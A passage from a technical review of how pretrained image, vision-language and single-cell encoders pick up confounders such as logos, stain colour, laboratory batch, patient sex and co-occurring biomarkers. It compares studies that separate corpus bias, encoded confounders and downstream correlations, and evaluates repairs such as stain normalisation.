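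Adding the logo lowered accuracy by 4.5 points with CLIP and by at most 0.6 points with the other encoders. With the logo present, CLIP's head made 78 errors. In about 55 per cent of them it wrongly predicted "garbage truck", compared with less than 15 per cent of the errors with the other encoders. All the heads were trained on the same truck pictures, so the logo's correlation with garbage trucks was the same for each, and the difference must come from the encoders. In the ridge regression example, this corresponds to keeping the correlation *r* fixed and changing the confounder scale γ.

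The evidence from the fish images is weaker. Accuracy with SimCLR fell from 82.2 per cent to 78.6 per cent on images with people, but it was similarly low on images without people, so people alone do not explain the drop. BarlowTwins had a clear gap between the two sets. The errors are better evidence of a shortcut. In more than 70 per cent of the errors with SimCLR and BarlowTwins, the wrong answer was one of the six fish, out of 16, that appear with people most often. The figure was 55.4 per cent for the network trained on labels, but that network had an advantage because its training had included the labels of these fish and trucks.

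Kauffmann and colleagues attribute both cases to the pretraining objectives. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to match two crops of the same picture. An angler often fills the centre of the picture, so both crops are likely to include part of the person, and recognising the person is enough to pair them. A logo in the corner is often missing from one of the crops, so it helps less. For CLIP, a face or a printed name can help identify the right caption.

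This account is plausible and consistent with the theory of which features encoders retain during pretraining, but Kauffmann and colleagues did not test it by retraining an encoder with different crops or captions. CLIP's training images also came from a different collection, so its sensitivity to logos could come from its data as well as its objective. The researchers found that removing the features most responsive to text restored CLIP's accuracy on the images with logos, which supports the claim that text caused the drop.

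### A change of image resizing

A confounder can also be an unnoticed property of the whole image. Kauffmann and colleagues examined systems that detect manufacturing defects by comparing a new photograph with photographs of defect-free products. PatchCore compares features from a frozen pretrained network, while D2Neighbors compares pixels.

PatchCore and D2Neighbors both learned from images shrunk with a crude method that left fine-grained noise. Kauffmann and colleagues then shrank the test images with a better method that smooths out this noise. They measured performance by F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed defects and false alarms. Across five types of product, PatchCore's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.85. D2Neighbors' average fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent.

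The images had improved, but the detectors had counted the noise as part of the difference between products. D2Neighbors has no pretrained encoder and was affected more, so this failure does not require pretraining. PatchCore's worst result was on toothbrushes, where its score fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that its pretrained features respond so strongly to the bristle pattern that a thin bent bristle no longer stands out after smoothing.

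### Sex and race in a chest X-ray model

An encoder may represent properties of the patient as well as text and noise that are irrelevant to diagnosis. In *Risk of Bias in Chest X-ray Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) looked for sex and racial identity in the embeddings of the CXR foundation model. Its developers pretrained it on natural photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. The second stage used a contrastive loss that treats images with the same disease label as positive pairs.

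Glocker and colleagues compared it with a DenseNet-121 they had trained to detect disease in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They ran both models on CheXpert's test images and drew a sample of 3,000 patients, 1,000 each from the Asian, Black and White groups. The sampling also corrected for differences in age and in how common each disease was.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. For each of the first four directions, they compared pairs of groups with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men fall below some value, the gap is at least 15 percentage points. The table shows how many of the four directions differed significantly between groups after correction for the number of tests.

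| Groups compared | CXR foundation model | CheXpert model |
|---|---|---|
| Male and female | 4 | 0 |
| Asian and Black | 4 | 2 |
| White and Asian | 3 | 1 |
| Black and White | 3 | 1 |
| No finding and fluid around the lungs | 3 | 3 |

Both models separated patients with and without fluid around the lungs along three directions. The foundation model also separated patients by sex and race along most of the same directions. As in the ridge regression example, a head trained with a penalty is more likely to use these directions if they correlate with the diagnosis, because they carry the most variance.

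A statistically significant difference may still be small. With 1,000 patients in each group, a gap of about six percentage points is significant at the 5 per cent level before correction. The tests also covered only four directions of the embedding, so the CheXpert model may encode sex along other directions with less variance.

The study also cannot show why the foundation model encodes these properties more strongly, because the two models differ in architecture, training data and objective, and only the CheXpert model had trained on images from the collection used for testing. Sex affects the anatomy visible in a chest X-ray, so a general encoder could represent it even if its corpus were balanced. Corpus bias could also have contributed. If some diseases were more common in one sex in the pretraining data, the contrastive loss would have rewarded the encoder for using sex to match images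 by disease.

Glocker and colleagues did not train diagnostic heads on the embeddings or compare error rates between groups, so they showed a risk of unequal performance but did not measure whether it occurred. Their concern about access is still well founded because the developers provided the model only through an interface that returns embeddings. Users could train new heads but could not fine-tune the encoder, and full fine-tuning was the better remedy in the yellow-square experiment.

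### Misleading context in models that answer questions

Encoders also supply the visual input for models that answer questions about images. When such a model fails, the cause could be the encoder, the language model or the connection between them. *SpurLens* is an automated method for finding the cues that mislead these models. For each object, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 lists things that often appear beside it, such as a road. An object detector then ranks images by how clearly they contain each cue, and the tested model answers whether the object is present in the highest- and lowest-ranked images.

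The measure for recognition is the gap between two probabilities:

gap = *P*(yes | object and cue) − *P*(yes | object without cue)

The hallucination measure has the same form but uses images without the object. The following percentages are averages over object types in MS-COCO, the collection of everyday scenes.

| Model | Object recognised with cue | Object recognised without cue | Absent object reported with cue | Absent object reported without cue |
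|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

All five models recognised objects less often without the usual cue and reported absent objects more often with it. The method tests many cues for each object and reports the one with the largest gap, so these are estimates for the most harmful cues. Choosing the largest of many noisy estimates also tends to exaggerate the gap, although the paper found larger gaps than in a random comparison. Some objects may also be harder to see outside their usual surroundings, perhaps because they are smaller or partly hidden.

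Describing the problem in the prompt did not help much. On another image set, Qwen2-VL's recognition gap rose from 6.2 points with the ordinary prompt to 8.1 points when the prompt named the strongest misleading cue.

In the earlier comparison, classifiers trained on Qwen2-VL's image encoder had an average gap of about 6 points, close to that of the full model. The researchers conclude from this that the encoder contains bias, but they do not claim to have found the root cause. Other results suggest that the encoder is not the only source of errors. When the researchers removed the parts of each image that showed the object, Qwen2-VL still answered that it was present in 35.3 per cent of MS-COCO images with the cue and 15.1 per cent of those without it. The model also identified objects in 5.5 per cent of tests with a completely black image, which contains no visual cue for the encoder to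 pass on.

### Laboratory batches in single-cell models

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Laboratories use different equipment and chemical procedures, which differ in which genes they detect reliably. Cells of the same type can therefore look different when they come from different batches, a problem biologists share with pathologists.

In *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) tested two encoders that learn by predicting hidden genes. Geneformer, pretrained on 27.4 million human cells, takes a list of a cell's genes ranked by relative activity. scGPT, whose largest version was pretrained on 33 million cells, takes each gene's activity as one of 50 levels. Kedzierska and colleagues used the embeddings without further training because biologists often explore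 data without cell-type labels.

One of their five datasets combined pancreas cells from five sources. Both encoders could bring together experiments that used the same technique, but generally kept apart those that used different techniques. In a two-dimensional map of Geneformer's embeddings, the cells clustered mainly by batch and the cell types were indistinguishable. scGPT's embeddings separated some cell types but were still structured mainly by batch.

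Across all the datasets, batch explained a larger share of the variance in Geneformer's embeddings than in the original data. Geneformer may not have added information about the batch, because the share can also rise when a model loses other information. Suppose batch accounts for 2 of the 10 units of variance in the original data, or 20 per cent. If an encoder keeps those 2 units but reduces the other 8 to 4, batch's share rises to 33 per cent.

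Kedzierska and colleagues compared the two foundation models with three simpler methods. One selects the 2,000 genes whose activity varies most between cells. The others, Harmony and scVI, adjust to each dataset and can correct for differences between batches. On most datasets, all three methods grouped cells by type better than the foundation models did. Harmony and scVI had the advantage of training on those datasets, but selecting variable genes involves no training.

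scGPT mixed batches better than Harmony and scVI on two datasets that combined technical differences with differences between donors. Its developers had used both datasets in pretraining, however, so this result may not carry over to new data. More pretraining data did not always help either. The version of scGPT trained on 33 million cells from many tissues grouped cell types slightly less well than one trained on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells, even for some other tissues.

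The encoders may have learned their pretraining task poorly. When scGPT predicted hidden genes without its cell embedding, it did worse than a method that always predicted the average. Masked prediction may also reward an encoder for recognising the batch, since the sequencing technique affects which genes are detected. Kedzierska and colleagues question whether this kind of pretraining suits cell embeddings, but did not test whether batch information lowered the loss.

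### Newer single-cell results

In a larger comparison, *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 single-cell models and reached a similar conclusion, with some exceptions. They used 13 datasets to evaluate the embeddings without further training. Six of these datasets appeared after October 2025, too late for any of the models to have been trained on them.

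Hou and colleagues compared models with a traditional baseline that selects 2,000 variable genes and compresses them to 50 numbers. On a stomach dataset with 20 cell types and four batches, they used the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, to measure how well automatic clusters matched the cell types. The baseline scored 0.65. Only SCimilarity scored higher, at 0.68, and the best of the other models scored about 0.57.

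Most models separated biological variation from technical noise poorly. SCimilarity, scCello and UCE mixed batches better than the baseline on one measure. Hou and colleagues warn that a model can appear to mix batches well because its embeddings are poor overall. An encoder that placed cells at random would mix batches perfectly but be useless for biology, so a batch-mixing score is informative only alongside a score for how well the embeddings separate cell types.

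*Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (2026) reports that Geneformer's cell embeddings were robust to the versions of the reference genome and processing software, and to how cells were preserved. They were more sensitive to whether a laboratory had sequenced whole cells or only their nuclei, which yield far fewer detected genes. Even so, the embeddings grouped cells by type better than the original data did.

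These results can be partly reconciled with the pancreas study, because a software update changes the measurements less than a different sequencing technique does, and both studies found problems when the technique changed. The studies disagree more directly about whether Geneformer's embeddings improve on the original data. That disagreement could come from differences between the datasets and between versions of the model, since the newer study examined larger models.

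The newer study then fine-tuned Geneformer to recognise cell types using only whole-cell data. Unseen data from nuclei then clustered mainly by cell type. In the linear examples of inherited bias, a confounder that never varied during fine-tuning kept its effect, but fine-tuning Geneformer, a nonlinear model, on one platform reduced the effect of platform differences.

### Biomarkers that occur together

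Apart from sex and race, the confounders in these cases are technical artefacts or features of the scene, but a confounder can also be a disease process. Researchers train models to predict biomarkers, such as mutations that guide treatment, from ordinary stained slides, which could make testing faster and cheaper. Many biomarkers occur together, so a model can predict one by detecting another.

In *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined shortcut learning in AI cancer tools (University of Warwick, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, 2026). Their study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer (The Pathologist, *Are AI models cheating in biomarker predictions*, 2026). The tools' performance often depended on related biomarkers, tumour grade or the total number of mutations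 in the tumour.

One example is a mutation in the BRAF gene, which often occurs with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which faulty DNA repair leaves errors in short repeated sequences. Suppose 150 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and 60 of these also have a BRAF mutation. Of the other 850 tumours, 40 have the mutation. A model that identifies MSI perfectly and predicts a BRAF mutation only when MSI is present would detect 60 of the 100 mutated tumours and correctly classify 810 of the 900 others as unmutated, for a balanced accuracy of 75 per cent. Among patients with MSI, it would predict a mutation for everyone, so its balanced accuracy would be 50 per cent.

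The study made this kind of comparison by testing models within subgroups, such as patients with MSI or patients with high-grade breast cancer, and found that accuracy fell substantially. This is good evidence that the models relied on the property that defines the subgroup, although a biomarker may also be harder to recognise in a more uniform group of tumours.

They also compared the models with tumour grade, which pathologists already assess from how abnormal the cells and tissue look. The University of Warwick reports that the models reached accuracy scores of just over 80 per cent for certain biomarkers, compared with around 75 per cent for grade alone. A developer who compared the model only with chance would greatly overestimate what it adds to a pathologist's report.

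A test at another hospital might not expose this shortcut, because BRAF mutations and MSI may occur together there too. Measures such as the robustness index and CRoMa would not detect it either if they were set up with the hospital as the confounder, because MSI would be counted as biology. An encoder should retain information about MSI, which is useful for diagnosis and is itself a prediction target. The remedy is therefore to change the downstream data and evaluation, for example by including enough tumours with only one of the two biomarkers.

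## Comparisons that separate encoded confounders from corpus bias

Comparisons between released encoders suggest that corpus bias is not the only reason encoders record the hospital a slide came from. If it were, an encoder pretrained without any slides should reveal little about a slide's origin, and encoders pretrained on the same slides should carry hospital traces of similar strength, regardless of pretraining method. The comparisons contradict both predictions, although most of them change several things at once.

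### An encoder that learned from photographs

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* tested 20 pathology encoders and DINOv2-B, an 86-million-parameter model trained on everyday photographs. Nearest-neighbour probes measured how well each encoder's embeddings predicted the source hospital.

| Dataset | Hospitals | Hospital accuracy, DINOv2-B | Hospital accuracy, pathology encoders | RI, DINOv2-B | Pathology encoders with a lower RI |
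|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 2 | 0.912 | 0.913 to 1.000 | 0.561 | 12 of 20 |
| TCGA 4×4 | 4 | 0.573 | 0.480 to 0.786 | 0.540 | 1 of 20 |
| Tolkach-ESCA | 3 | 0.492 | 0.535 to 0.941 | 0.876 | 6 of 20 |

DINOv2-B identified the hospital well above chance on all three datasets. A hospital skew in its corpus cannot explain this, because the corpus consists of everyday photographs rather than slides. Even if it included a few microscope images, the encoder is unlikely to have learned from them to tell two particular Dutch hospitals apart.

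The hospital information comes from the test images themselves. In Camelyon, tiles from Utrecht are much more purple than tiles from Nijmegen, so an encoder that represents colour will tend to separate them.

Even an untrained network's embeddings retain some visual information. Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues (2025), in *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data*, tested a large network with its initial weights. A head trained on its embeddings distinguished tumour from normal lymph-node tiles with 76 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with 88 per cent after pretraining on photographs and 93 per cent for the pathology encoder Midnight-12k. Probing such a network for hospital would be an even stricter control than probing DINOv2-B, because no corpus could have influenced the result.

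DINOv2-B's training corpus contains no slides, so it has no hospital skew, but it may still affect the encoder in other ways. Colour and sharpness often correlate with content in photographs, which may have made the encoder more sensitive to both. When Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders on images whose compression correlated with class, the encoders also became more sensitive to other low-level traces. A corpus without slides could similarly strengthen an encoder's response to stain.

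The Camelyon scores also show that pretraining on slides does not always make biology more dominant. DINOv2-B had a higher RI than UNI2-h (0.515) and Prov-GigaPath (0.375), although it recognised tumour tissue less accurately than any pathology encoder. The RI comparison is uneven because it covers 68 per cent of the tiles for DINOv2-B and at most 46 per cent for the others. But on CRoMa, which compares distances for every tile, DINOv2-B's median of 0.05 is still higher than that of 11 pathology encoders.

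DINOv2-B did much worse on TCGA 4×4, where it identified the cancer type with 61 per cent accuracy, against 88 per cent for the best pathology encoder. Pathology pretraining clearly helps with this harder task, but it doesn't always strengthen the hospital signal. The TCGA hospitals were harder to identify from the representations of CONCH, CONCHv1.5 and Midnight-12k than from those of DINOv2-B.

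### Encoders trained on slides from one archive

Midnight-12k and Phikon both learned from slides in TCGA, the public cancer archive. On Camelyon, Midnight-12k has a median CRoMa score of 0.11, which means that biology influences its representation of a typical tile more than the hospital does. The reverse is true for Phikon, whose median is −0.20. This gap of 0.31 is almost half the range across the 20 pathology encoders.

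Using the same archive does not mean that the two encoders saw the same data, and they differ in several other ways.

| | Midnight-12k | Phikon |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining slides | About 12,000 | About 6,000 |
| Cancer types | 32 | 16 |
| Tiles used in training | 384 million random draws | 43 million |
| Method | Modified DINOv2 | iBOT |
| Parameters | 1.1 billion | 86 million |
| Numbers in each embedding | 3,072 | 768 |
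| Median CRoMa, Camelyon | 0.11 | −0.20 |
| Median CRoMa, TCGA 4×4 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Median CRoMa, Tolkach-ESCA | 0.58 | 0.17 |

iBOT hides patches of an image from a student network and trains it to match a teacher's output at those positions. DINOv2 combines this task with matching whole views of the image. Midnight-12k also started from weights that DINOv2 had learned on photographs, and its developers randomly varied the strength of the stains during training.

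That variation in stain is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, but published tests haven't established whether it is the cause. When Karasikov and colleagues added it to the training of a smaller encoder, the average score on one set of diagnostic tasks went from 0.754 to 0.753. They kept it because they hoped it would make the encoder more robust to staining. We can't judge from task accuracy whether it did, because an encoder can lose much of its information about which hospital a slide came from without becoming better or worse at recognising tumours.

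*OpenMidnight* (Grandhi, Chihoub and colleagues, 2026) built an open replication of Midnight-12k and varied parts of the recipe. Training on a random quarter of the slides lowered the average task score only from 0.815 to 0.807. After the same number of steps, a model started from random weights scored 0.78, compared with 0.80 for one started from DINOv2's weights. These comparisons also measured task performance, so they don't show which difference between Midnight-12k and Phikon affects the hospital signal.

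The replication makes a direct test affordable, since Grandhi and colleagues estimate that one training run of their latest version costs about $800. A team could pretrain the encoder twice on identical tiles, once with stain variation and once without, and compare the CRoMa scores. Any difference beyond the usual variation between runs would come from the method.

Hibou-B and Hibou-L offer a closer comparison, because both were trained with DINOv2 on the same company's collection of more than a million slides. Hibou-B's median on Camelyon is −0.09 and Hibou-L's is −0.44, although they recognise tumours equally well. Hibou-L is larger and was trained on 1.2 billion tiles instead of 512 million, so size or training length may explain the gap. But Hibou-L is less robust only on Camelyon, since the two models' medians are almost the same on the other two datasets.

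Results from other model families suggest a stronger role for the corpus. Virchow and Virchow2 score 0.16 and 0.20 on Camelyon, and UNI and UNI2-h score −0.03 and 0.04. Encoders from the same developer often have similar scores, which could reflect shared slides, but developers also reuse their training recipes. Phikon and Phikon-v2 score −0.20 and −0.21, although Phikon-v2 was trained on nearly ten times as many slides from a wider range of sources. The larger corpus did not noticeably reduce the hospital's influence, though the method and model size also changed.

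### Overlap with the test data

Midnight-12k's score of 0.40 on TCGA 4×4 is far above the runner-up's 0.16. Midnight-12k was trained on TCGA, so it may have seen some of the test slides, or others from the same hospitals.

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* examined this with a larger version of Tolkach-ESCA, which contains 13,800 tiles from three sources outside TCGA and 2,500 from TCGA. Midnight-12k's median CRoMa was 0.60 on the tiles from outside TCGA and 0.82 on the TCGA tiles. A CRoMa of *m* means that neighbours from the same hospital with different biology are (1 + *m*)/(1 − *m*) times as far away as neighbours from another hospital with the same biology, so these medians correspond to ratios of 4 and about 10.

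Every encoder improved on the TCGA tiles, so much of an encoder's gain on them does not come from pretraining on TCGA. Even DINOv2-B's ratio rose by a factor of 1.21. The median factor was 1.36 for the nine pathology encoders whose pretraining had included TCGA and 1.26 for the other eleven. Phikon's was 1.35, so pretraining on TCGA did not by itself produce Midnight-12k's large gain. Midnight-12k also had the highest score outside TCGA, so the overlap probably exaggerates its lead but is not the reason for it.

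Camelyon avoids most of this problem. Of the 20 encoders, only GPFM is known to have trained on Camelyon slides, and that did not make it robust there. Its median was −0.10, and a probe identified the hospital almost perfectly.

### Learning method or data

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that Clever Hans effects come mainly from the learning method, because encoders use different cues for the same pictures. In pictures of garbage trucks whose logo misled CLIP, they found that SimCLR and BarlowTwins relied on the truck itself. In pictures of people with fish, all three encoders responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish, and CLIP focused on faces.

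The weak response to fish is a separate fault. If an encoder barely represents the fish, a head has little information about them to learn from, and even a mild correlation between people and certain species can lead it to predict the species from the people. Kauffmann and colleagues describe the weak response as a suppression of useful features that persists even with very large pretraining datasets.

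The encoders differ in training data as well as method. CLIP learned from captioned images on the web, while the released versions of SimCLR and BarlowTwins learned from ImageNet. Separating the effects of method and data would require using each method on both kinds of data. The table shows how many points of accuracy the truck classifiers lost when the researchers added a logo to the test images.

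| Pretraining data | Matching two views | Matching images to captions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.3 (SimCLR) | Not tested |
| Captioned web images | Not tested | 4.5 (CLIP) |

If SimCLR lost about 4.5 points after training on the web images, the data would explain the result. If it still lost about 0.3, the method would be the better explanation. A loss in between would suggest that both matter. Without results for two of the combinations of method and dataset, the evidence fits all three possibilities.

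Comparing SimCLR and BarlowTwins with the network trained on labels is cleaner because all three learned from ImageNet pictures. Heads on the two self-supervised encoders did worse on fish with people, which could be due to pretraining without labels but not to a difference in pictures.

Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that uneven pretraining data also contribute. The data and the training method are hard to treat as competing causes, because matching two crops favours the angler only if anglers appear in the pictures, and a logo helps to match an image to its caption only if the caption contains something related to the logo.

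Stojnić and colleagues' experiments provide some of the missing evidence because they varied the corpus and the image alterations separately. Each change alone affected how strongly their encoders responded to camera traces, so both the data and the method matter. For hospital signals, the results from DINOv2-B and the Hibou pair support Kauffmann and colleagues' position better than their own comparison with CLIP does.

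### Catastrophic inheritance

Other researchers put more of the blame on the corpus. Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, use "catastrophic inheritance" for harm that reaches downstream tasks from biased pretraining data. They divide such bias into low quality (duplicates, noise and leaked test data), skewed distributions and unethical content. They write the harm as a function:

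CI = *g*(*D*_down, *f*(*D*_up, *M*, *A*_up), *A*_down)

Here *D*_up is the pretraining data, *M* the model and *A*_up the pretraining method. Together they produce the pretrained model *f*, which a developer adapts to the downstream data *D*_down with method *A*_down. The function *g* stands for the resulting harm.

This formula allows for more causes than the verbal definition, which requires biased pretraining data. Even if *D*_up is perfectly balanced, *f* can encode the stain because of *A*_up, and the harm can be large if *D*_down links the stain to the diagnosis. This failure would not count as catastrophic inheritance under the verbal definition.

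In a position paper that mostly collects results from other work, Chen and colleagues discuss the balance of concepts in image-text corpora. CLIP's developers collected at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each of 500,000 visual concepts. Chen and colleagues credit this balancing for CLIP generalising better than similar models trained on LAION-400M, a less curated collection. Many concepts still had far fewer than 20,000 pairs, and chatbots and image generators built on CLIP also handle rare concepts poorly. This weakness spreads downstream from a gap in the corpus, and explaining it doesn't require a confounder.

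They also cite experiments on noisy labels in pretraining. Noise always reduced performance on data unlike the training data, but it reduced performance on similar data only when more than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. An ordinary held-out test could therefore miss the problem, as it could with a hospital shortcut.

### Label noise in medical pretraining

Sun, Han and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of corpus bias in medical models in *From Pretraining to Pathology*. They corrupted labels at different rates and found that the skewness and kurtosis of the models' feature and output score distributions fell as label noise increased.

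Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average of ((*x* − μ)/σ)³, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis uses the fourth power instead and is high when a few values lie far from the rest. Suppose a feature is 1 for the 5 per cent of images that show a rare cell type and 0 for all others. Its skewness is about 4.1 and its kurtosis about 18. If the feature is instead 1 for a random half of the images, its skewness is 0 and its kurtosis 1. A fall in both measures can therefore mean that features have become less specific, and Sun and colleagues interpret it as a loss of the fine detail needed in tasks such as pathology.

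Adding two terms to the fine-tuning loss pushed skewness and kurtosis back up without changing the pretrained backbone. This made models more robust and more accurate across domains at various noise levels. The tests included PLIP, a pathology model trained on images and text from Twitter.

*A new era in computational pathology* (Chanda, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) notes that automated collection of image-text pairs inevitably brings in noise. The paper reports that PLIP's corpus contains 208,414 pairs, of which 116,504 come from Twitter posts, 59,869 from replies and the rest from a general web collection. A reply may discuss the diagnosis, but it may also joke about the picture or ask for another stain.

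Sun and colleagues controlled the corruption, so their experiments are good evidence that errors in a corpus can damage an encoder. But random errors do not link any hospital to a diagnosis, so the experiments do not explain why representations contain hospital information. They may help explain why that information dominates in some encoders. If noise weakens the biological features but not the stain features, the hospital has more relative influence on the representations. Testing this would require measuring CRoMa on encoders pretrained with different amounts of label noise.

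### Firefighters and fire trucks

A shortcut may also come more from the downstream data than from the encoder. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues reached this view in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) using BEE, a method that looks for shortcuts in the weights of a linear head.

BEE uses an encoder such as CLIP that can embed both images and words. Each class starts with the embedding of its name as its weight vector, and training on labelled images then moves these vectors. Next, a language model and a dictionary remove every concept related to a class, leaving ones that should not affect the answer. BEE ranks each remaining concept *c* for class *k* by the score

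*s* = *w*ₖ·*M*(*c*) − min over all classes *j* of *w*ⱼ·*M*(*c*)

where *w*ₖ is the trained weight vector and *M*(*c*) the concept's embedding. A high score means that the concept fits this class much better than it fits at least one other.

BEE linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck" for a head trained on ImageNet. The researchers generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firefighters, and checked them by hand. The classifier recognised the peafowl in every picture of the first set but in only 5.3 per cent of the second. It classified 93.4 per cent of the second set as fire trucks, although none of the pictures showed one.

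Păduraru and colleagues then tested networks trained on ImageNet without CLIP. ResNet-50's accuracy on peafowl fell from 100 to 30.1 per cent when firefighters appeared in the pictures. Because such different networks failed on the same pictures, the researchers concluded that the shortcuts come more from the downstream dataset than from the foundation model. They add that formally separating the two sources is still an open problem.

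Their evidence shows that ImageNet alone can teach a network this association. It does not show that CLIP lacked the association beforehand, since firefighters and fire trucks also appear together on the web. BEE's score can't distinguish these sources either, because it uses the final weights. If *w*⁰ is the initial weight vector and *w* the trained one, the similarity to a concept splits exactly into two parts:

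*w*·*M*(*c*) = *w*⁰·*M*(*c*) + (*w* − *w*⁰)·*M*(*c*)

The first part was present before the head was trained on ImageNet, and the second came from that training. If a concept's similarity were 0.50 at the start of training and 0.55 at the end, most of it would come from CLIP. Reporting the two parts separately would roughly indicate where each shortcut began.

The drop in accuracy also depended on the network. With firefighters in the picture, accuracy on the peafowl fell by 95.4 points for AlexNet, an early image network, but by 18.5 points for the more recent Swin-B. Both were trained on ImageNet, so the training data cannot explain this difference.

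The downstream origin is clearer in another of their tests, which classified written reports of chest X-rays as "finding" or "no finding". Reports without a finding often mentioned the examination, whereas the others named a disease. When the researchers added "chest examination" to every report, recall rose by 2.1 per cent for "no finding" and fell by 2.2 per cent for "finding". The phrase doesn't change a report's meaning, but it is misleading because the labelled reports associate it with "no finding".

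A dataset such as ImageNet can be a source of either downstream correlations or corpus bias, depending on how it is used. Its link between firefighters and fire trucks is a downstream correlation for a head trained on ImageNet on top of CLIP, but corpus bias for an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to another task.

### How the three problems combine

The three problems arise at different points, so they call for different tests and remedies.

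| Problem | Origin | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus bias | Skews, gaps, errors or false associations in the pretraining data | Pretrain again on a corrected corpus with everything else unchanged, then compare | Correct the corpus, or fine-tune on examples that contradict the false association |
| Encoded confounder | Visible differences between hospitals that pretraining rewards or fails to remove | Probe the embeddings or compare neighbours, using every combination of hospital and diagnosis | Change the pretraining method, or correct the images or embeddings |
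| Downstream correlation | The way a team collected its labelled data | Tabulate diagnosis by hospital, then vary the correlation with the encoder fixed | Balance or reweight the data, and collect missing combinations |

A head on a frozen encoder can learn a hospital shortcut from its own training data only if the embedding encodes the hospital and the hospital correlates with the label. The shortcut can form without corpus bias, but corpus bias can make it worse by causing the embedding to encode the hospital more strongly or the biological features more weakly. Both changes increased reliance on the hospital in the ridge regression example.

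The experiments with planted associations showed that corpus bias can also cause errors when the downstream data contain no correlation, and balancing those data may not remove all of these errors. Correcting the corpus would not stop an encoder from recording a stain that still helps it match two views of a slide.

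## Repair experiments and what they reveal about the cause

Researchers have tried to reduce the hospital's influence in the image, the finished embedding, the head and the encoder's weights. A successful repair doesn't prove that the fault began in the part that was repaired, since a head can learn to ignore a stain that the encoder should never have emphasised. Failed repairs can be more informative. If a team removes most of the colour differences and heads still use information about the hospital, colour was not the whole cause.

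### Recolouring the images

Stain normalisation, the recolouring step that Lin and colleagues tested, has several variants. Reinhard's method shifts and stretches each colour channel until its mean and standard deviation equal those of the reference image:

new value = μ_ref + (old value − μ) × σ_ref / σ

One way to normalise stain colour is to match each channel's mean and standard deviation to those of a reference image. If a channel has a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 20, and the reference has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 30, a pixel at 190 moves to 215. Macenko's method instead estimates the colours of haematoxylin and eosin in the image, calculates how much of each dye every pixel contains, and redraws the image in the reference's dye colours.

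Either method can remove biological differences along with staining differences. A tile full of dark tumour nuclei is darker on average than a tile of connective tissue, but Reinhard's method gives both the same average colour if a developer applies it tile by tile.

In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on pathology encoders. They trained heads on 6,400 lymph-node tiles from two Dutch hospitals, setting the Cramér's V between hospital and diagnosis to 0, 0.5 or 1. In the 1,600 test tiles, the training correlation was reversed.

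Without normalisation, the AUC fell almost to zero at V = 1, meaning the heads ranked nearly every normal tile as more suspicious than nearly every tumour tile. Macenko's method helped but did not solve the problem. With Reinhard's method, the AUC stayed near zero for several encoders, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the heads were still relying on colour differences the method left in the images. They note that the PathoROB team also found Reinhard's method less effective than Macenko's.

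Colour differences can survive because a mean and a standard deviation don't fully describe a distribution. Suppose half the pixels in one image have the value 1 and half have −1. In another image, a fifth have the value 2 and the rest have −0.5. Both images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but an encoder could easily distinguish them.

Macenko's method helped much less when Zhang and colleagues planted no correlation and tested heads at an institution that had supplied no training slides. On lung cancer slides, the AUC rose for four of six encoders and fell for two, with an average gain of about 0.01. On lymph node slides, it rose for three and fell for three. With or without normalisation, the institution was easy to identify from the few directions along which the embeddings varied most. Heads therefore use colour when it predicts the label in the training data, but a large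 part of the hospital signal must come from something else, as Lin and colleagues also concluded.

### Replacing the image with a description

Zhang and colleagues proposed a more radical change to the input. Their method, GLMP, converts images to text before embedding them. The pathology encoder Virchow2 first sorts a slide's tiles into ten groups. GLMP then prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model for images and text, to describe the tissue in each group from 25 sample tiles without mentioning technical artefacts. A text encoder turns each description into a vector. A tile's final embedding is an average of the ten vectors, weighted towards the groups the tile most resembles.

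A linear probe identified the hospital from GLMP's lymph-node embeddings with 62 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probe's accuracy was above 99 per cent for every pathology encoder in the comparison. When hospital and class label were perfectly correlated in the training data and the correlation was reversed in the test data, classifiers trained on GLMP's embeddings still classified lymph-node tiles almost perfectly. On lung tissue, GLMP's performance also fell, but it was the only method with an AUC above 0.5.

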